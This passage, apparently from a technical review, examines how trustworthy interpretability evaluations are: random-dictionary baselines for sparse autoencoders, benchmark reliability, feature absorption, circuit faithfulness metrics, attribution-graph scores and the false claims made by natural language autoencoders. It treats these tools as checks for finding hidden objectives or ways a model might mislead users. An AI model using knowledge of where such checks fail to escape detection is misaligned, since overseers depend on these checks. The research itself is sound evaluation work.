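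All of these tests assume that each concept is a straight direction in activation space, which is the assumption most favourable to dictionaries. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, examine what happens when that assumption fails. Models may arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example, and some concepts take up many dimensions while others take up one. JumpReLU entries respond to everything on one side of a flat boundary, so they fail on concepts that no flat boundary can separate. TopK allows a fixed number of active features, so it reconstructs a concept poorly if the concept has more dimensions than that. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that plots of reconstruction against sparsity, the usual way to compare designs, can't show which design finds more concepts.

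### Partly random dictionaries on a real model

Korznikov and colleagues then tested dictionaries on real activations, mainly from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. These come with no list of true features to compare against, so they measured how well a dictionary scores when part of it cannot be learned. They fixed some of its components at random values and trained the rest as usual on 500 million tokens. The results give a null baseline for the scores that researchers cite as evidence of good features.

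In the frozen-decoder version, the directions of the 73,728 entries stay random, and training can adjust only which inputs activate each entry. In the frozen-encoder version, what each entry responds to stays random, and training adjusts the entry's threshold and direction. The soft-frozen version lets the directions move but keeps their cosine similarity with their random starting points at 0.8 or more.

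The researchers used four scores: fraction of variance explained (FVE), interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. For interpretability, a language model describes a feature from texts that activate it, and another instance of the model uses the description to predict which other texts activate it. Sparse probing takes the single feature that best separates two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately it classifies new examples. Causal editing swaps feature values so that the model being studied places Paris in Japan, then checks that it still answers that people in Paris speak French.

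The table gives the results for BatchTopK dictionaries with 160 active features per token.

| Dictionary | FVE | Sparse probing (chance = 0.50) | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's headline figures compare the best baseline on each measure with the trained dictionary: 0.79 against 0.85 for reconstruction, 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. No single random dictionary achieved all four baseline scores. The frozen decoder was the best of the three baselines at probing, but it left 43% of the variance unexplained, almost three times as much as the trained dictionary.

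The results still weaken the scores as evidence that the features found correspond to human concepts. If a developer reports a probing accuracy of 0.72, training the directions added only 0.03, because random directions reach 0.69. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of entries, some will line up with any given concept by chance.

The editing score has a separate weakness. On Llama-3-8B, one of the frozen dictionaries failed completely, with an FVE of zero and probing accuracy at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained dictionary. The score averages two things, whether the targeted fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same. An edit that does nothing leaves the other facts unchanged, which would explain why the failed dictionary scored nearly 0.5.

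### What the baselines leave standing

The soft-frozen dictionary is the most impressive of the baselines, but also the least random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given direction lying within the permitted distance of any starting point is less than 1 in 10^315. They infer that the dictionary can't have aligned with real concepts and must be combining nearly random directions efficiently. But in a space of 2,304 dimensions, an entry can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with almost any other direction, so training can move it substantially towards a real concept.

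A stricter limit reduces this effect. When the researchers required a similarity of 0.95, which allows a tilt of only about 0.3 towards another direction, FVE fell from 79% to 69%, but the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. So the tilt may explain some of the baseline's reconstruction, but it doesn't explain most of its probing and editing scores.

Across two models and three layers, with three training runs each, trained dictionaries were significantly better than the frozen versions on FVE in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a critique of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone who proposes a new design train the three baselines alongside it and report the gap for each score.

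Other work has found larger gaps between trained and random dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses dictionary features to match items in formal mathematics, knowledge graphs and lists of terms in different languages. As a control, the researchers replaced the encoder with a random one of the same width and sparsity, and fixed in advance how many wins would count as success. The trained dictionary did significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons, and the random one did worse than the model's raw activations on every task. This control was easier to beat than those of Korznikov and colleagues, who trained the remaining parts of each dictionary to compensate for the random ones. In vision models, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) reports that dictionaries with random directions needed more active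 features than trained ones and left more of the variance unexplained in every setting.

Whether trained dictionaries are the best tool for a practical task is a separate question. Several studies have found that ordinary classifiers detect concepts better than trained dictionaries do, and that simple prompting is better at steering a model's output. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that trained dictionaries can outperform simple baselines, at least on steering.

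A poor sparse probing score is a warning sign, but an excellent one leaves open how much a dictionary has missed. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked the scores in SAEBench, the standard test suite for dictionaries, on 35 dictionaries trained on artificial data with known features. Sparse probing scores rose with true recovery, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on features the dictionaries were large enough to contain. But with 16 features per classifier, almost every dictionary scored above 99% on the single-feature test cases, while true recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

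Two other SAEBench scores did worse. Both measure how precisely researchers can remove one concept by switching off features, and both could fall as training went on, which would imply that an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one. Chanin also built a perfect dictionary from the known features, and it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones on one of the two measures, spurious correlation removal. He recommends that researchers stop using both scores.

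### Dictionaries for a model that has learned nothing

While the frozen baselines randomise the dictionary, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained ordinary dictionaries on the activations of models whose parameters were random rather than learned from text. The features were about as interpretable as those from trained models, by inspection and by automatic scoring, and the usual quality scores were broadly similar. A later version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, limits the claim to "many settings" across a range of model sizes and ways of randomising.

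A plausible reason is that a random model still receives real text, and its activations depend on the words in that text. A dictionary for such a model can have an entry that is active on the word "Texas" and gets an accurate label, but the label describes the text, since the model has learned nothing about Texas. In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter relays replies from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others, who accepted the result but said that the automatic labelling method could partly explain it.

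At least one measure distinguishes trained models from randomised ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares dictionaries that differ only in their random starting point and counts the features that reappear. A large share reappeared for a trained GPT-2, but a far smaller share did for a randomised GPT-2, even though its automatic interpretability scores could still be high. A feature that reappears isn't necessarily a concept the model uses, but reappearance is better evidence of one than a measure on which a randomised model also scores well.

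### Checking a dictionary against a list of concepts

The true concepts are known for artificial data but not for a real language model, so researchers can instead list concepts that the model evidently knows and look for each one in the dictionary. Anthropic tried this on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 and called it feature completeness. The model could list the boroughs of London, but the researchers couldn't find a feature for every borough, even in their largest dictionary. The result is the share of listed concepts that have a feature, not the share of everything the model knows. A list of boroughs or chemical elements is also much easier to write than a list of the ways a model might mislead its users.

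A tester also needs a rule for deciding whether a feature matches a concept, and in a large dictionary some feature will nearly always seem to match. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for vision models, using everyday scenes with labelled objects and photographs of birds annotated by people with 312 attributes, such as the colour and pattern of each body part. For each attribute, the researchers looked for the feature whose activity best matched the annotation, and scored the match by F1. They also allowed groups of up to three features, because a dictionary may split "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and another for bellies.

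They then subtracted the score of an untrained dictionary from each score, since larger dictionaries get more accidental matches. To set an upper limit, they trained a classifier for each attribute directly on the model's activations. This also checks that the model represents the attribute at all, because a dictionary shouldn't be faulted for lacking a feature for an attribute the model doesn't represent. All the dictionaries scored well below this limit, so the activations contained information about the attributes that individual features, or small groups of them, didn't capture.

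Klotz and colleagues also ran three existing scores on trained dictionaries, an untrained dictionary and random activations. The first measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to each other, and it hardly changed across the three. The second trains a predictor to link features to attributes, and it separated them on the everyday scenes but not on the bird photographs. The third measures whether images that are close together in the model's activations stay close together in the dictionary's features, and it was higher for the untrained dictionary than for the trained ones.

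A feature could still match an annotation by coincidence. If most spotted birds in the sample sit on branches, a "branch" feature will match "spotted breast". Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as the same bird with a plain and a spotted breast, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off with that attribute. The score on this test fell to nearly zero for the untrained dictionary and for random activations.

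Larger dictionaries did not always do better on the edited pictures. For TopK dictionaries on the bird photographs, the match with the annotations improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 entries, but the response to the edits peaked early, then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, the two scores were nearly uncorrelated across dictionaries when the matching allowed groups of features. Checking a concept list only by correlation can therefore make a dictionary's coverage look better than it is. Klotz and colleagues tested only vision models. A similar study of a language model would need pairs of texts that differ in exactly one concept.

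### Feature absorption

A concept list can also include a concept whose dictionary feature works only part of the time. One common cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead.

Suppose a model's activation for "golden retriever" is the sum of a "dog" direction and a direction for the breed. A dictionary could reconstruct it with two active features, "dog" and "golden retriever". It could also fold the "dog" direction into the "golden retriever" feature and reconstruct the activation equally well with that feature alone. Training favours the second solution because its L0 is lower. The "dog" feature is then active on poodles and beagles but not on golden retrievers. If 150 of 1,000 mentions of dogs in a sample are of golden retrievers, the feature misses 15% of the mentions,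 even though it is active only on dogs. A researcher who labels the feature by reading the texts on which it is active will see only dogs and have no reason to suspect that it misses any.

To find the gap, a tester has to start from the concept, collect texts that contain it, and count how often the feature is inactive. They then check whether the active feature was instead a more specific one whose direction includes the general one. Without this last check, the tester has measured misses but hasn't shown that absorption caused them. The result is a miss rate for one feature on one set of texts, and a developer could publish this rate for every feature that a safety argument depends on. Measuring how often an analysis overlooks an objective planted in a whole model takes much more work.

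Reconstruction scores do not reveal absorption. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports both loss recovered and the absorption fraction, which measures the extent to which specific features have taken over the role of more general ones. Across one set of dictionaries, loss recovered stays between 92% and 98%, while the absorption fraction ranges from 19% to 65%. Absorption is worst in the sparsest dictionaries, which analysts also find easiest to read. More training data increased absorption. For the sparsest dictionaries, with roughly 430 to 450 active features per token, ten times as much data raised loss recovered from 92.1% to 93.0% and the absorption fraction from 48% to 65%.

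## How much of a behaviour a circuit explanation accounts for

A circuit explanation is a claim about which features produce a particular answer, something a dictionary doesn't show even if its features are good. In the Dallas example, the claim is that the model reaches "Austin" partly through Texas, and a reader will want to know how large that part is. If a behaviour recurs across many similar prompts, researchers can disable everything outside the circuit and measure how well the model still performs. For a single answer, they draw a graph of the features that led to it and calculate how much of the influence on the answer comes from error nodes.

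### A circuit for choosing the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small continues text such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the most likely wrong answer is "John". They scored the model by the difference between the two names' logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. Across 100,000 generated sentences, the average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one.

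GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which copy information from one token to another. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, finding the heads that affect it most, then the heads that affect those, and so on. Their circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others use this to steer later heads away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

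"Interpretability in the Wild" tested its circuit by mean ablation, replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on other sentences. These sentences used the same templates but with three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps what the sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next.

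Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if it performs about as well as the whole model. If F(M) is the model's average logit difference and F(C) is the average with everything outside the circuit disabled, the gap is

|F(M) − F(C)| = 0.46

so the circuit keeps 3.10 of the 3.56, or 87%. The odds for the right name drop from 35 to 1 to about 22 to 1.

The 87% figure covers less than it seems to, because the test left all of GPT-2's MLP blocks switched on. These are layers of neurons, between the attention layers, that process each token separately. The figure therefore measures what 26 heads achieve with the help of all the MLPs. When Wang and colleagues disabled every MLP block after the first layer, the model couldn't do the task at all.

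A faithful circuit can also be missing half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two separate chains of heads, either of which can produce the answer alone. A researcher who finds one chain gets a faithfulness of 100% and never learns about the other. Wang and colleagues' completeness test removes the same set of heads K from both the circuit and the model, and compares what is left:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

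If K is the whole first chain, removing it leaves the circuit empty, so the circuit fails. The model still produces the answer through the second chain, so the incompleteness score is large. A complete circuit has a small score for every possible K.

GPT-2 has backup heads. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They included eight of these backup heads in their circuit.

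Wang and colleagues couldn't test every K, the set of heads removed from both the circuit and the model, since even 26 heads have 67 million subsets. They tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and found only small differences between the circuit and the model. They then ran a search that added heads to K one at a time to make the difference as large as possible, and found sets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The faithfulness score is also 87%, but a high incompleteness is bad because it means the circuit and the model behave very differently with those heads removed. These sets mix heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues couldn't interpret most of the sets.

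The third criterion, minimality, guards against padding. The whole model is a perfectly faithful and complete circuit for any task, but it explains nothing. For each head v, the researchers looked for a set K such that removing v as well as K makes a clear difference:

minimality = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

Every head passed with a difference of at least 1% of the original logit difference. The test is lenient because researchers may choose a different K for each head.

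The three criteria can disagree. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and a group of heads that lower the correct name's score. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so it would have looked like the better explanation in a report that gave only faithfulness. Removing heads at random showed that it was much less complete than the full circuit, although the search for the worst K did similar damage to both.

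Wang and colleagues also tested the circuit by using it to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names occur twice. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the text, and the model then preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit.

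### One circuit, many percentages

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the same circuit with small changes to the test. They list six choices that every such test involves, including which parts to disable, what to replace them with and at which tokens. The seven earlier studies they reviewed each used a different combination.

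One choice is whether to disable heads or connections. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by disabling heads, so each head they kept also kept its connections outside the circuit. When Miller and colleagues disabled all the connections outside the circuit, the median score at the circuit's own token positions was well over 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Miller and colleagues find the result concerning because this version of the test corresponds most closely to what Wang and colleagues claimed.

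Replacing each disabled activation with one from a single other sentence (resample ablation) instead of an average lowered the scores. The drop was statistically significant when heads were disabled but not when connections were. Disabling the parts outside the circuit at every token, instead of only at the positions the circuit specifies, also lowered the scores. Scores rose with the number of sentences used to calculate the averages. The circuit scored higher on sentences that mention the wrong name first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John...") than on those that mention the right one first.

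Even the arithmetic changes the result. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences and then calculated the percentage. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and averaging those gives a substantially higher figure. An invented example with two sentences shows how:

| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 5.0 | 3.6 | 72% |
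| Second sentence | 1.0 | 1.6 | 160% |
| Average | 3.0 | 2.6 | 116% |

The ratio of the two averages is 2.6 / 3.0, or 87%, while the average of the two percentages is 116%. Averaging the percentages gives every sentence the same weight, whether the model has a strong preference on it or barely any.

Percentages for single sentences can also be absurd. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit "recovers" 20,000%, and Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Even without these outliers, scores varied widely between sentences. The circuit matches the model on average partly because sentences on which it overshoots offset those on which it falls short. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the worst case along with the average.

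Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in the two other published circuits they examined. These results don't show that Wang and colleagues found the wrong heads, because each version of the test tests the circuit on a slightly different task. Zero ablation deletes all information from outside the circuit, including the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to work that out. Mean ablation over sentences with the same templates supplies that information. Miller and colleagues argue that the best circuit for a set of prompts isn't defined until someone chooses the ablation, and they demonstrate this on tiny models whose mechanism is known in advance. A score of "87% faithful" therefore can't be checked or compared with another circuit's score unless the report describes the whole test.

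### Random circuits and other tasks' circuits

A high score means little if a random circuit of the same size would score about as well. Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned criteria like those of Wang and colleagues into statistical tests that compare a circuit with random ones. Circuits deliberately built into a model did well, while circuits that researchers had found in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

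The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) addresses another weakness, which is that researchers can choose the task and the size of the circuit. It tests circuit-finding methods on the same tasks and models and scores their circuits over a range of sizes. It also has separate scores for how well a circuit performs the task and how closely it matches the full model. A circuit with a faithfulness of 150% would score well on performance and badly on matching the model.

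A circuit can outperform random circuits and still reveal little about the task it is supposed to explain. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this in five open models on six tasks, including addition, logic, the indirect-object task and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every attention head and MLP block by its estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the components kept in at least half of the examples.

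These circuits were consistent across examples. In the median case, 89% of the parts that mattered for a single example belonged to the task's circuit, or 78% under a second scoring method. For most tasks, removing the circuit also lowered accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size and mix of heads and MLP blocks, and many reports would present no further evidence.

Li and Subramani then removed the circuits of the *other* tasks. On average, accuracy dropped almost as much as when they removed the task's own circuit, with a difference of 0.7 percentage points under one scoring method and 5.4 under the other. The effects were similar because the circuits shared most of their parts. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Addition was a partial exception, since removing the parts found only in its circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy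 on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

Repeating the experiment with individual neurons reversed the pattern. The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, since removing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points more than removing another task's. But they described few of the individual examples, since only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for one example belonged to the task's circuit.

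Dictionary features could in principle combine the strengths of both. In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, however, feature circuits behaved much like neuron circuits and were only slightly more consistent. Ameisen and colleagues describe something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

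In Li and Subramani's comparison, the scoring method also affected the circuits more than the task did. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of parts they share divided by the number of parts in either. Circuits from the two scoring methods overlapped by 0.23 for the same task, while circuits from a single method (the one behind the 89% above) overlapped by 0.56 for two different tasks.

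Li and Subramani also discuss a more charitable reading: models may use the same general machinery for many tasks, in which case overlapping circuits are an accurate finding. The results also don't refute the indirect-object circuit, which Wang and colleagues built by hand from particular heads at particular tokens, with no MLP blocks. But removing another task's circuit requires no new tools and can distinguish a mechanism for addition from a part that the model needs for everything, which the comparison with random parts can't do.

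### Replacing neurons with features

All the tests so far need hundreds of prompts of the same form. Most requests to a commercial model don't come in that form, so Ameisen and colleagues built graphs for one prompt at a time. Their dictionary is a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the model's MLP blocks. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the output of the MLP blocks at that layer and all later ones.

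The largest feature dictionary trained for a small 18-layer research model had 10 million features, a reconstruction error of about 11.5% and an average of 88 active features per token. The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7% and an average of 235 active features per token.

Features that imitate the MLP blocks well enough can replace them. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the output of every MLP block in the small model with the features' output and ran the result, which they call the replacement model, on its own. It chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases.

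The 50% figure comes from a test set containing only tokens that the original model predicted correctly and with less than 80% confidence. Leaving out the easy tokens made the test harder, while leaving out the ones the model got wrong may have made it easier, so 50% is not the agreement rate on ordinary text. The figure is also for the small model, whose dictionary has about half the reconstruction error of Haiku's.

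An imitation that is wrong half the time can't explain individual answers. It goes wrong partly because each layer works with the imperfect output of earlier ones, so errors add up. Ameisen and colleagues therefore make a separate copy for each prompt, called the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record how far the features' output is from the real MLP output at every layer and token, and add this difference back as a constant. If the features produce 6 where the real value is 10, the copy adds 4. They also freeze the attention patterns (which tokens each head reads from, and how strongly) and a rescaling step at their values from the original run.

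The copy now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, but that is no evidence that the features are right. Any dictionary would give the same match, even one with no features, because the constants would then supply the whole MLP output. The useful measure is how much of the answer depends on the constants, which appear in the graph as error nodes.

### A worked graph

The graph has nodes for the prompt tokens, the active features, the errors and the likely next tokens. The weight of each connection is the amount one node adds to or subtracts from another. Because attention is frozen, these contributions are linear, so the weights going into a feature add up to its total input.

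To calculate influence, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the weights and rescale them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. An error that pushes against the answer therefore counts as much as one that pushes towards it. The rescaled weights form a matrix A, with a row for each receiving node and a column for each sending node.

In a small invented graph with one feature, the output gets 0.8 of its input from the feature and 0.2 from an error node. The feature gets 0.75 of its input from the prompt and 0.25 from a second error node. The prompt doesn't feed the output directly, so its influence on the output is the product of the shares along the path through the feature, 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

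In a real graph, influence can take an enormous number of routes of different lengths. The matrix A contains the one-step routes, A² contains the two-step routes, and so on. The sum over all of them is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^-1 − I

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula on the right gives the whole sum in one calculation. In the small graph, the row of B for the output looks like this:

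| Source | Route to the output | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | direct | 0.8 |
| Error at the output | direct | 0.2 |
| Prompt | through the feature | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 |
| Error at the feature | through the feature | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 |

The feature only passes on influence it receives, so the last two rows already include its 0.8. All influence starts either at the prompt (0.6) or at an error node (0.2 + 0.2). The replacement score is the share that starts at the prompt, here 0.6.

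The completeness score is more lenient because it counts the share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors, even when some of the input does. The score is the average of these shares, with more important nodes weighted more heavily. In the small graph, the share is 0.8 for the output and 0.75 for the feature. If the output has a weight of 1 and the feature is weighted by its influence, 0.8, the score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) / 1.8, or about 0.78.

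The replacement score falls further below completeness as the routes get longer. Suppose an answer depends on a chain of five steps, and 10% of the input at each step is error. Completeness is 0.9, because 90% of each node's input is explained. The replacement score is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so over 40% of the influence on the answer comes from something the dictionary failed to reproduce.

### Scores for real graphs

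Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the small model completes with "telephone". They compare their dictionary with a per-layer version of the same size, in which each feature contributes only to its own layer.

| Dictionary (10 million features) | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

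A developer who published only completeness would make the cross-layer and per-layer graphs look almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78. Path length probably explains much of the difference between their other reported scores. On another prompt, influence took an average of 2.3 steps to reach the output in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. Raising each graph's completeness to the power of its average path length gives about 0.60 and 0.40, close to those scores. Since the path lengths come from a different prompt, the match may be partly luck.

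Shorter paths raise the score, but they can misrepresent the model. On a prompt that asks for the country Copenhagen belongs to, the per-layer graph shows a chain of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers, while the cross-layer graph moves all of them into the first layer. The per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other, which the cross-layer graph doesn't. If the model works the way the per-layer graph shows, the cross-layer graph describes it less accurately despite its better score.

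These are scores for complete graphs, which can have millions of connections. Before anyone reads a graph, Ameisen and colleagues prune it, which means that they remove the nodes and connections with the least influence. They count removed nodes as errors when they score what remains. In the small invented graph, pruning the only feature would reduce both scores to zero. For a prompt in which the model completes the acronym of an invented security group, they show how completeness falls as the graph shrinks:

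| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning reportedly cuts the number of nodes tenfold in general, while reducing completeness by only 20%. But someone who studies the 55 nodes of the default graph is working with a completeness of 0.70, which is lower than the full graph's. The replacement score is presumably lower still.

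A dictionary that imitates the model better overall doesn't always get a better replacement score. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in joint work with other laboratories, trained per-layer dictionaries for GPT-2 and then fine-tuned one of them to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the reconstruction error hardly changed and the replacement score worsened from 0.723 to 0.705. Adding a linear shortcut to each layer's dictionary lowered the reconstruction error without improving the replacement score, probably because the shortcut also passed on the errors of earlier layers.

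### Testing the graph against the real model

The replacement score depends on the graph alone, so the real model may work differently even when the score is 1. Researchers have to intervene on the model to find out, as in the Dallas example.

For 20 prompts on the small model, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in turn and measured how much the later features changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. Features with a large influence in the graph therefore usually had a large effect in the model, but rank correlation compares only the order of the effects, not their size.

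They also applied the same perturbation to the local replacement model and the original model and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. After that, the difference grew quickly from layer to layer. Larger dictionaries, which reconstruct activations better, did slightly worse on the direction of the changes and much worse on their size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen rescaling step causes the errors in size. They conclude that their circuit descriptions may be accurate only "at a very coarse level".

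The interventions in the case studies are an easier test to pass than these averages, though they look more convincing. With attention frozen, an intervention on one feature is almost certain to change the next feature as the graph predicts, because the intervention and the graph's connection are calculated in nearly the same way. A meaningful test checks whether the effect carries on to later features and to the answer.

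The researchers also choose how strongly to intervene on a feature. Setting it to zero often isn't enough to change the model's answer, so they set it to a negative multiple of its original value. In one acronym example, a multiple of −1 had little effect, but −5 had a clear effect.

Haiku correctly answers 36 + 59 with 95, and the graph for this problem has one path for the final digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 for the last digit. The approximate size stayed right, as the graph predicts. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, from 6 plus 6, but Haiku answered 91. The experiment confirms that separate paths handle the final digit and the approximate size, but not that the researchers know exactly what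 the final-digit path computes.

### What the scores leave out

The graph takes the attention patterns as given, so the score doesn't measure how well they are explained. Ameisen and colleagues use the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" in the prompt leads to "Sally" in the answer, but not that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. Influence that flows through a frozen attention head counts as explained, so a graph like this can score well while leaving out the only interesting step.

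The indirect-object task would probably have the same problem. The circuit Wang and colleagues found consists mainly of heads that direct other heads towards "Mary" and away from "John". A graph with frozen attention would run from the input "Mary" to the output "Mary" and omit how the heads direct one another. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues mention a proposed extension that covers attention, but nobody had reproduced it on an open model when they wrote.

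Ordinary graphs also leave out inactive features, although some answers depend on them, and the omission doesn't lower a graph's score. Ameisen and colleagues describe features in Haiku that represent "can't answer" and that the model suppresses when it recognises a name. To explain why the model invents facts about a person, researchers need to know why those features were inactive.

Published case studies usually show a much simpler diagram than the graph that the researchers scored. The Dallas diagram has a handful of labelled boxes, each standing for features that the researchers grouped by hand. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams account for. The diagrams often leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features for "this is a math problem", so a low score wouldn't necessarily mean that a diagram is misleading. The researchers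 leave readers to judge whether the groups are sensible, and leave measuring how much information is lost between the graph and the diagram to future work.

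## How often plain-language readings of activations are wrong

People wrote the labels in the Dallas diagram after reading texts that activated each feature. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method called a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which skips this step and turns an activation directly into a few short passages of English (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Many of the sentences in these passages describe the text that the model was processing, so anyone with the text can check them, and most of those that give specific details are false.

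### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation, inserted into its prompt where a word would normally go, and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor tries to reproduce the original activation from these passages alone. It can do this only if the passages carry information about the activation.

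Copies of the model can't do either job without training. The verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word, so it produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start. They cut off text snippets at random points and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to describe what a language model would be "thinking" about there. For a snippet on Korean history that broke off in the middle of "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty", Claude wrote that the dynasty's name had to be completed. The researchers then trained the verbalizer to produce such summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. Claude saw only the text, so the summaries are guesses about the activations. After the warm start, the NLA typically has an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

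The next stage is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each. Descriptions that lead to a smaller squared error get a higher reward. The reconstructor is trained on the same descriptions, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer's style close to that of the warm start. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs began to produce garbled text while the FVE rose.

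The finished NLAs for three Claude models reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, calculated the same way as for a sparse dictionary. Because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every activation to the same length, the score measures only how well the direction matches. Training never compares the sentences with the facts. A false sentence earns as much reward as a true one if it leads the reconstructor to the same vector, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean 70% of the text is true. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than those for two smaller Claude models, yet its descriptions did best on four of five tests of how much they reveal. Differences between the models make that comparison hard to interpret.

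### Counting the false sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims and check them against the text. They found false claims "at a substantial rate," which stayed roughly flat during training. The text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% about a named person or thing, and 24% about details such as quotations. False claims were usually related to the text's subject. For example, the description of a text on Korean historical records included a chronicle that the text never mentioned.

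Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is milder, warning that NLAs "sometimes" make false claims about the text and that readers can easily catch these by checking. "Sometimes" understates the problem, because about three in four of the tool's specific claims lack support.

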